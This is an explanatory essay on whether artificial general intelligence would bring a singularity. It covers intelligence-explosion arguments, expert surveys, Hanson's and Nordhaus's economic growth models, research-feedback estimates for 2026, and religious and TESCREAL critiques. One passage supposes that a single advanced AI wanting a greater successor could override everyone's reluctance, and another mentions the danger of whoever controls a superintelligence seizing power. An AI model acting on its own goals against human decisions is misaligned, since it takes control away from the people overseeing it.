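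Chalmers answers critics of the concept of general intelligence with an argument that does not rely on it. The argument requires a self-amplifying ability, G, meaning that a system with more G can build systems with even more. It also requires another ability, H, that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H scientific skill. If G explodes, H does too. Chalmers admits that H might be poorly related to G in some cases. Better programmers are not obviously happier or wiser, though they may be better at creating systems that are.

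This answers Müller's objection, but it weakens the claim that AGI triggers the singularity. An explosion in programming skill could begin with a machine that can't do other work, such as practising law, and a general machine would start one only if its programming skill were high enough for the feedback to sustain itself. The remaining argument is about programming skill, which an AGI may have, but a narrower machine could have as much of it or more.

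### What might prevent it

Chalmers thinks that defeaters, particularly a lack of will, are the obstacles most likely to stop a singularity. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or the machines might not want successors. When he discussed this at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create a greater one could be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance, at least if it was the first.

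The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) finds several problems with Chalmers's reasoning, and considers the most serious to be that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity. That would make the forecast false, but it would not refute the link between AGI and superintelligence, because Chalmers's argument assumed from the start that no disaster would intervene.

Other defenders of the intelligence explosion have also narrowed their claims. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. They set aside most of the meanings Sandberg found for "singularity", and do not assume that Moore's law will continue or that progress in AI is accelerating. Yudkowsky likewise insists that the intelligence explosion is a separate thesis from general economic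 acceleration, which people had also begun to call a singularity.

Yudkowsky also describes two ways the explosion might fail. In his "intelligence fizzle", engineers build a machine as able as John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and a million copies achieve only a little more than one. Humans remain cheaper to produce, and life goes on much as before for centuries. In "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over mental work and growth speeds up smoothly. In his third scenario, a single AI improves itself explosively. He argues for the third but presents the size of the returns as an open problem, and nobody has yet measured it for machines that do most of their own research.

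*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further in this direction. Its definition of recursive self-improvement includes cases in which people still do almost all of the work or the gains "quickly fizzle out". On that definition the process has clearly begun, but this does not imply that an explosion will follow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses how people should prepare for issues such as new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the danger that whoever controls a superintelligence might seize power. Chalmers and Müller both accept the reasoning behind this, that an event with such large consequences deserves attention even at a low probability, but this reasoning is not evidence that an explosion will happen.

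The probability matters more for private decisions. Thorstad gives the example of people who pay to have their brains or bodies preserved in the hope that a future superintelligence will upload them. The longer the singularity takes, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company to go out of business. A transhumanist who accepts Thorstad's doubts about growth has less reason to sign up.

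### What researchers expect

Before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, he and Müller asked researchers how long the step from AGI would take. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, told respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The PT-AI results page gives these median answers from 170 responses:

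| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The most-cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 75% is well above the medians of three of the four groups, so the AGI conference must have supplied a large share of the answers. People who attend such a conference are likely to be unusually optimistic about AGI. Müller and Bostrom warned in their invitation letter that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied, and they appealed to people who thought the exercise "futile or misguided" to take part anyway. Some sceptics did, since 28 of the 170 respondents said that the probability of human-level machine intelligence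 would never reach 90%.

The difference between the columns is more informative than the exact figures. Even at the AGI conference, the typical respondent gave superintelligence only a 15% chance within two years. Most of these researchers did not expect the takeoff of days or weeks that Bostrom had called the singularity hypothesis. But every group put the chance at 50% or more within thirty years, which is roughly the period Chalmers means by "soon after".

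The question did not mention self-improvement. Someone who expected human engineers to spend twenty-five years improving the first AGI could have answered 90% for thirty years and still rejected the intelligence explosion. Walsh, who does reject it, predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was only thirty or forty years away, and thought that we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

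## The singularity as runaway economic growth

Good, Vinge and Chalmers all tied the singularity to minds greater than ours. Economists can instead define it by the speed of economic growth, which doesn't require superhuman minds. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, uses the word for a period of growth so fast that "the intuitions of standard economics begin to crumble". Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate, worked out this meaning in most detail. In IEEE Spectrum (2008), he describes a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends, with uneven and dizzyingly rapid change thereafter".

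### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's evidence is a two-million-year history of the world economy. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population, which is reasonable for periods when extra production mostly fed extra people. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output over such a span. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer population estimates. He then fitted the 54 data points with a plain sum of exponentials and with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) curve, which allows each new way of growing to replace the old one either suddenly or gradually.

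| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, CES curve | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 4700 to 4900 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903 (sum) or 2020 (CES) |

Hanson preferred the CES curve because the unnamed mode in the sum seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry. On the CES curve, that change was still under way when he wrote, which is why the actual economy doubled in about 15 years rather than six. The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the foraging economy, and the industrial economy grows about 140 times faster than the farming economy.

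He explains the jumps by supposing that a new sector appears inside the old economy and grows at a much faster rate. Most fast-growing sectors slow down once they are limited by the size of the whole economy. Very rarely, one changes the other sectors so much that the whole economy begins to grow at its rate. The new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

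If the next jump is as large as one of the previous three (Hanson includes the one from the growth of animal brains to foraging), the CES curve gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would be 67 million times larger after a year. The sum of exponentials gives a doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

The method is less successful at predicting dates. By the same reasoning, the sum puts the next jump in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. The CES curve, which he preferred, puts it in 1976 or 1996 based on the two earlier economic modes, but both years had already passed without a jump. He still thought a new mode might come within a century. He had published two other estimates in June 1998. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to the Extropians' list, allows for a jump within about 50 years, while *Is a singularity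 just around the corner?* suggests about 150 years.

His later figures also need care. Econlib (2008) quotes him as expecting growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy that doubles in 15 years would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Dividing the CES curve's six-year doubling time by them gives roughly the quoted range.

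Three jumps are a tiny sample, and the history may not consist of separate modes. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also have produced the fast growth of the last two centuries. Hanson tried fitting a continuously accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. His own curves missed by less than 2%, although they have more adjustable parameters. In the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another jump.

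On this account, singularities have happened before, without AI. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), a blog post about Hanson's article, draws this conclusion. But the earlier ones would have disappointed a transhumanist. An economy that doubles every 909 years grows by less than 5% in a sixty-year lifetime, so no early farmer could have noticed a change in the growth rate. Only an observer who could compare one millennium with another would have seen that farming transformed human life beyond recognition.

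### Workers that factories can make

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives Hanson's candidate for the next jump: "Machine intelligence on a human level, if not higher, would do nicely." He has written most about uploads. According to *Economic Consequences of AGI*, he regards the arrival of whole brain emulation as the jump to a new growth mode and expects unrestricted copying to push uploads' wages down to subsistence.

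Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, however rich the economy is, but an upload can be copied as fast as factories can make computers. Output then pays for more workers, who produce more output, even though none of them is cleverer than the person whose brain was scanned. The engineer-machine would have the same effect. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) treats the two alike and finds that machines able to replace human labour could raise the steady growth rate tenfold or more, while wages might fall as fast as computer prices. People who live on their wages could therefore be ruined even as the economy grows faster than ever before.

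Such a boom does not require new ideas. Suppose that machines do all the work, that each year they produce goods worth 60% of their own cost, and that their owners use half of this income to buy more machines. The stock of machines and the economy then grow by 30% a year. Tom Davidson uses roughly this rate as the threshold for explosive growth in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

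The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that results like this rest on a "knife edge". If output rises slightly less than in proportion to capital, diminishing returns eventually slow growth. If it rises more than in proportion, output goes to infinity. The example above assumes exact proportion, which nobody has shown to hold in the real economy. But the slowdown can take a long time, so although the objection is strong against infinite output, it is weak against economic upheaval. If output rises with the 0.95th power of capital, growth that starts at 30% a year is still about 21% after the stock of machines has increased a thousandfold.

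### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in American economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) starts from the falling cost of computation, which dropped by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. If information technology can replace labour more and more widely, the gains from cheaper computing should eventually spread through the whole economy.

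His model turns on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper. Above one, plentiful machines can keep output growing with hardly any workers. Below one, workers become the scarce input and hold growth back. When the elasticity is above one, as Hanson explains in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived six signs to look for:

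| Expected as a singularity approaches | What the data showed | Sign present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Productivity growth slowed | No |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Wage growth slowed | No |
| Capital goods become rapidly cheaper | Outside computing, prices fell slowly | No |
| Capital grows relative to output | It shrank slightly relative to output | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share rose slowly | Yes |
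| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | The share rose slowly | Yes |

Even the two signs present implied that growth would not exceed 20% a year for at least a century. The best estimates of the elasticity were below one. Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near, and suggested that his tests could give early warning of one.

The results show that cheap computing had not set off a singularity by the late 2010s. They are weak evidence about AGI, because no technology covered by the data could do most of a worker's job. The tests would also miss some singularities. Accelerating wages are a sign of one in Nordhaus's model, but wages may collapse in Hanson's model of machine intelligence. And if a new sector doubled every two weeks, it could grow from a millionth of the economy to the size of the whole in about 40 weeks, with very little warning in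 national statistics.

### When research feeds on itself

Nordhaus's model leaves innovation alone. AGI could also speed up innovation, and growth economists have an equation for that:

dA/dt = A^φ R^λ

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. It is positive if knowledge helps, and negative if the easy discoveries are gone and the rest are much harder. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

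With a fixed number of human researchers, progress speeds up in percentage terms only if φ is above one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed more and more research. Studies of software, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 study for Forethought, also put it below one.

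AI adds a second loop. Suppose that better technology lets the same computers run more or better artificial researchers, so that R rises in proportion to A. Choosing units so that R = A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

and, as with the growth laws behind Solomonoff's model, A reaches infinity at a finite date if φ + λ is greater than 1 and at no finite date otherwise. Take φ = 0.5, and multiply the right-hand side by 0.1 so that technology starts out growing at 10% a year. If λ = 0.75, the exponents add up to 1.25 and A = 1/(1 − t/40)⁴. If λ = 0.25, they add up to 0.75 and A = (1 + t/40)⁴.

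| Years elapsed | φ + λ = 0.75 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 30 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 40 | 16 | 55 | no finite value |

Machines do all the extra research in every column. So AGI could take over every laboratory and growth could still slow, if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a second model that also compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. The model's threshold need not fall at human-level capability or any other particular level, and progress can be rapid on either side of it.

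### Estimates for 2026

When φ is below one, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. Economists can estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) without knowing either exponent, because during steady progress it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues measure technology as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system to a given standard. They assume that efficiency has tripled each year. Staff and computing power for research have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about one, which is the threshold.

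That would settle the matter only if research effort rose in proportion to efficiency. To check this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a system's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

They compare this with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

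The conclusion is fragile, however. The fourfold figure comes from the system card of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The 9% is an average over a period in which, according to the paper, the benefit of each point was probably increasing. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%. The growth rate of efficiency matters even more. In one estimate the paper lists, efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole training process. Using that rate instead of the tripling, with research effort unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself.

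They do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They cite an August 2025 METR survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

### Bottlenecks

A feedback loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a system takes two steps that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. Thorstad's argument about the slowest tenth of the work has the same form. Some steps also have little room for improvement, since a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents with robots that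 help to pick apples, and suggest that so far the agents have been making the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

Experiments may be the tightest limit. Ten thousand copies of the engineer-machine could keep thinking of new training methods, but they would have to share the chips needed to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. Perhaps the main open question is how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

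A lack of computing power can hold back progress even when the ideas already exist, because many improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large systems. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If compute is fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising efficiency further, even to a million, leaves capability at 100.

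Money can ease these limits. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make the next systems more capable, even if nobody improves an algorithm. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether AGI is necessary or sufficient

A singularity in the economic sense does not require AGI. If Hanson is right, farming and industry have already caused two. Uploads could cause the next, and in Nordhaus's model sufficiently versatile machinery would be enough.

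Some of AGI's generality does matter for economic growth, though, and it matters more than it does for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output, and they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. A system that excelled at AI research and little else could improve itself rapidly while the economy hardly changed. A future jump in economic growth requires machines that can do most of what workers do, because otherwise the remaining human jobs will limit it.

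AGI is not sufficient for runaway growth either. By definition it does intellectual work, so people or machines still have to lay bricks and repair power lines. It also has to be cheap, since firms will not replace an engineer with an AGI that costs more to run than the engineer's salary. Firms must then adopt it, and they have been slow to adopt existing AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

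Cheap AGI combined with capable robots would probably be enough for a jump of Hanson's kind, because factories could then make workers. For growth to keep accelerating after the jump, the feedback through research, chips and data would also have to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

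## Critics who call the singularity a religion or an ideology

Thorstad, Walsh and Nordhaus asked whether machines would cause runaway progress. Other critics ask why so many people believe they will, and suspect that the belief owes little to evidence. Some trace it to Jewish and Christian hopes for a new world, and others to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

### A heaven made of software

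Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the forecasts in popular books about AI with ancient apocalyptic writing. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His main modern texts are two books by Hans Moravec and two by Ray Kurzweil. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, sets out the parallels in more detail, using texts such as the Book of Revelation and the letters of Paul:

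| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Forces of evil make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| The new world | A kingdom purified of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
| The new body | Glorified, angelic bodies | Machines that run a copy of the mind |
| The dead | They rise again | Computers simulate them closely enough to bring them back |
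| Why it must happen | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there inevitably |

The match with these two authors is close, but Geraci chose them because they promise immortality through uploading. Other writers on the singularity fit less well. Good's 1965 argument does not promise eternal life, and Hanson describes an economy of uploads working for subsistence wages, which bears little resemblance to heaven.

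Geraci describes the singularity as the moment when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes ours and uploading becomes possible. In his comparison with religion, uploading rather than AGI saves people, by giving them a new body and an escape from death. Someone who expects AGI to lead to superintelligence but expects no human to be uploaded does not believe in this form of salvation.

Geraci claims a causal link as well as a resemblance, writing that these beliefs "are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese culture has welcomed robots into ordinary life without promising an escape from the body. This suggests that religion affects how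 people imagine machines, but it is one comparison between two countries that differ in many other ways. The wish not to die could also have led independently to the Book of Revelation and Moravec's books. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death, a view people can share without knowing Christian scripture.

Geraci also looked for signs of influence. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, though they did not necessarily believe what they read. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

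In the 2010 article he says that the religious content matters whether or not the forecasts are plausible. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, goes further and says that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. These past failures may justify starting from a low probability, as Thorstad does for other reasons, but they do not cancel later evidence. If people would predict a great transformation just as often whether or not one was coming, then by Bayes' theorem the prediction itself should leave the probability unchanged. Critics still have to answer the other evidence that Kurzweil and Moravec offer, such as the long record of growth in computing.

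### Millennial thinking among transhumanists

Some transhumanists have made the religious comparison themselves. Sandberg made it as a warning in 1998, but not all of them meant it that way. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written that a new religion is needed. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association listed parallels between the singularity and the Millennium of Mormon teaching, including changed bodies, indefinite life and humans helping to resurrect the dead.

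Most transhumanists are not religious in the ordinary sense. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. About two-thirds called themselves atheists, agnostics or something similar.

The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), thinks people can have the habits of religious prophecy without the theology. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) treated religion as a possible partner of transhumanism. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, is more critical. It defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and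 replaced with a perfect one, and that a redeemer will cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. Hughes finds the same impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism, movements that both claimed to do without the supernatural.

He worries that millennial expectations bias how people judge risk. Someone who believes history must end happily will underestimate the dangers along the way, and someone who expects doom may see no point in precautions. He described the Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI as a messianic version of singularitarianism, in which a small group creates the redeemer.

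The evidence for the bias is partly indirect. Hughes starts from research showing that culture and personality affect how people judge risks, but most of those studies dealt with familiar risks such as handguns, nuclear power and mobile phones. He uses historical examples to extend the finding to the end of the world. He wants to separate sober estimates of catastrophe from the hopes and fears that come with them, and he does not conclude that the forecasts are false.

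Hughes finds millennial movements in China, India and the Islamic world as well as in Christian Europe, which also weakens Geraci's history. If the millennial impulse is that widespread, a Western writer could have it without getting it from Paul or Revelation, though details such as a new and purified body may still come from Christianity.

### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's objection does not depend on religion. "If and Then", his 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology, criticises arguments that begin with a merely possible technology and end with a demand for attention now. For example, a writer might say that *if* AGI can improve itself without limit, *then* we must decide today what values to give it. The writer first presents the machine as a possibility, then treats it as something on its way. Nordmann's evidence is the wording of such arguments. A year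 later he wrote for IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity, and Geraci counts him among the contributors who opposed all talk of the subject.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, superintelligence then has a 50% chance of following soon, and an upheaval has a 50% chance of following that. The whole sequence has a 20% chance of happening, so a writer who takes AGI for granted and goes straight on to the upheaval is treating a 20% chance as a certainty.

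Chalmers and Müller defend their interest in the subject roughly by arguing that even a 20% chance of upheaval would be worth preparing for. Nordmann answers that ethical attention is scarce, and that attention given to hypothetical machines leaves less for existing ones. They disagree about how much attention the possibility deserves, and a writer can take either side without treating the singularity as certain. Chalmers qualifies his claim with "absent defeaters", while Worley told recruits that the singularity was inevitable.

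### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think the pursuit of AGI comes from an ideology they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. The rationalists are an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

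Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* dates the acronym TESCREAL to when Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for that website. The full argument appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents the argument as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

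Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of those eugenicists remain widespread in the AGI movement. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead of "a presumably all-knowing system such as AGI".

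The last phrase describes something far beyond AGI, since a machine equal to one competent engineer would know about as much as an engineer does. Gebru and Torres reject the transhumanists' hopes, but here they treat AGI as if it were already superintelligence, as transhumanists often do.

### Shared history

Their claim about shared people, money and texts is the best supported part of the argument. Bostrom, who helped found the WTA, and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropians' debate of 1998, and Peter Thiel funded both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. Harris (2022), studying a different question in *The History of AI Rights Research*, also describes effective altruism and longtermism as "partly overlapping" with transhumanism. Six of the seven references in one essay on future suffering that Harris examined were to people from the transhumanist and effective altruist communities.

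The link to eugenics is real but looser. The biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, was a prominent eugenicist. Good's fallback of specially bred men and women also recalls eugenics, but he did not get the idea of an ultraintelligent machine from it. Transhumanists also count the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane among their forerunners, but he rejected the eugenics of his day as bad science and expected people to choose their own genetic traits.

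### Motives

Gebru and Torres need evidence about what the builders of AGI want before they can show that this tradition *motivates* its pursuit, because the ancestry of an idea cannot establish the motives of people who use it now. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed correlation and regression, but a doctor who uses regression today is not motivated by their aims.

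Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that transhumanism helps to explain how AGI became a research field of its own in the 2000s. Goertzel and Klein, who organised the first AGI workshop, were transhumanists, and Klein's main aim was immortality. Transhumanism explains less about the goal itself, because the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, already hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the Extropians. People can also want AGI for profit, for military advantage or out of curiosity, and the shared history alone does not separate ideology from these other reasons. A researcher could test the claim about motive by comparing AGI developers who had contact with these movements with developers who had none.

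### Harm

Researchers can study the AI industry's harms without settling which ideas influenced it. TIME reports that Gebru's institute has a separate line of research on the industry's dependence on poorly paid, precarious workers, many of them in the Global South. Those workers would be badly paid whether or not their employers admired Kurzweil.

Discrimination doesn't depend on AGI either. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misjudged about a third of darker-skinned women, while every program misjudged fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men. These were narrow systems with a defined task, the kind that Gebru and Torres recommend. But the example also supports their case, since the researchers could measure the errors only because the task was defined. Nobody can test a system meant to do everything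 as completely. This is a good argument for caution about AGI, but it doesn't depend on transhumanism.

### Guilt by association

Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied on the IEET's blog that the TESCREAL thesis is a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets and condemns each for its association with the others. "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, since Gebru and Torres can point to public funding and publications without supposing any secret plan. Hughes himself had made part of Gebru and Torres's historical case in 2012, when he complained that libertarians and singularitarians had come to dominate the transhumanist community with the help of Thiel's money.

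The complaint that critics lump different groups together is stronger. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets may have no opinion about uploading. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said that he had "never in my life met a cosmist". But Goertzel, who did more than almost anyone to organise AGI research, is one, and he published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. One influential cosmist can matter to the history of AGI even if the movement is small, but we can learn little from him about what the other groups believe.

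People in the grouped movements disagree most deeply about whether to build AGI at all. Some want to build it quickly, and others think it would probably kill everyone. Gebru replies that the two sides are selling the same secular religion, with a utopia in one version and an apocalypse in the other. She is right that both sides usually expect AGI to transform the world, and so share the belief that AGI would bring about the singularity. But that shared belief cannot by itself explain why one person builds AGI and another campaigns against it. They must also differ in their values, such as how much risk they will accept.

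The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that Gebru and Torres's thesis is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Even if Gebru and Torres were right about the origins of these ideas and the motives behind them, a eugenicist's forecast could still be correct, because the growth of machine intelligence depends on how hard each improvement is to find.

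### How a forecast can help to fulfil itself

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini look for the beliefs about history behind AGI forecasts. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists". They attribute a strong form of this view, that the transformation is inevitable, to Vinge and Kurzweil, and a weak form, that it is only likely, to Bostrom. They argue that both forms depend on assumptions about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress speeds up or stalls, and that technical knowledge cannot supply these assumptions.

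Fisher and Severini's most original point concerns Bostrom's use of expert surveys in *Superintelligence*, where he relied on researchers' expectations instead of the singularitarians' growth curves. They note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had helped to run, and that the response rate was 31%. If many respondents had absorbed Kurzweil's or Vinge's ideas, Bostrom would have been treating those ideas as expert opinion.

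The results fit this suspicion, since participants in the AGI conference were far more confident than the most-cited researchers that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of AGI. But even the most-cited researchers thought this was about as likely as not, so singularitarian influence at the conferences cannot fully explain the expectation.

They also argue that belief in AGI can bring it about. If governments and companies think AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to reach it before its rivals, and their spending makes it more likely. Similarly, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) holds that speculation about AGI, superintelligence and the singularity influences both computer science research and the AI industry's practices.

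This mechanism works better for AGI than for the singularity. If AGI is possible, enough money and effort may produce it sooner. Belief can raise the number of researchers and chips, but it cannot change how quickly research problems get harder, which the exponents in the growth equations represent. It therefore cannot by itself turn AGI into an intelligence explosion.

Fisher and Severini also apply their criticism to sceptics. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use has since reached about 92%. Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional, but the case shows that an S-curve can mislead a forecaster just as an exponential can.

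These critics go too far when they say that scientific proof cannot settle any of their three questions. Economists have begun to measure the factors that determine whether progress speeds up, and even rough measurements can show that some forecasts are wrong.

### What transhumanists expect

Transhumanists have always disagreed about whether a singularity is coming. Max More doubted it in 1998, and later critics within the movement objected to the politics of the idea. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* endorses a call to "set aside algorithms and avatars" and discuss political power, social responsibility and human agency. The argument is that companies and governments shape technologies through decisions about funding, regulation and use, so a transhumanist who only waits for a predicted date leaves those decisions to others. In the WTA's surveys, left-wing members outnumbered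 conservatives and libertarians by about two to one, and many of them wanted public control over who benefits from new technology.

The WTA also asked its members about sudden change, and almost a third predicted "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" as a result of emerging technologies (Reynolds 2008, *Transhumanists as Nihilists*). Reynolds, a critic of the movement, took this to mean that many members were promoting technologies they expected to do terrible damage. "Cataclysmic" usually suggests damage, but some respondents may have understood it as "drastic". The question also left out anyone who expected a slower or later singularity. It asked about emerging technologies in general, so a member who expected nanotechnology to cause the upheaval could have said yes without believing in AGI.

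Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports a later survey in which almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. So roughly two-thirds of the transhumanists had some sympathy for singularitarianism, about twice the share of WTA members who had predicted a cataclysm by 2040. The results are compatible because it is easier to support an idea "to some extent" than to predict an upheaval by a given year.

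The three groups in the 2013 survey account for nearly all respondents, so hardly anyone can have supported singularitarianism without transhumanism. Hughes found that support for transhumanism went with support for specific things such as longer lives, better minds, genetic choice and uploading. He thought singularitarianism was more obscure, because a person can expect the singularity without saying what it will be or when it will come.

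## How AI companies have used the words since 2023

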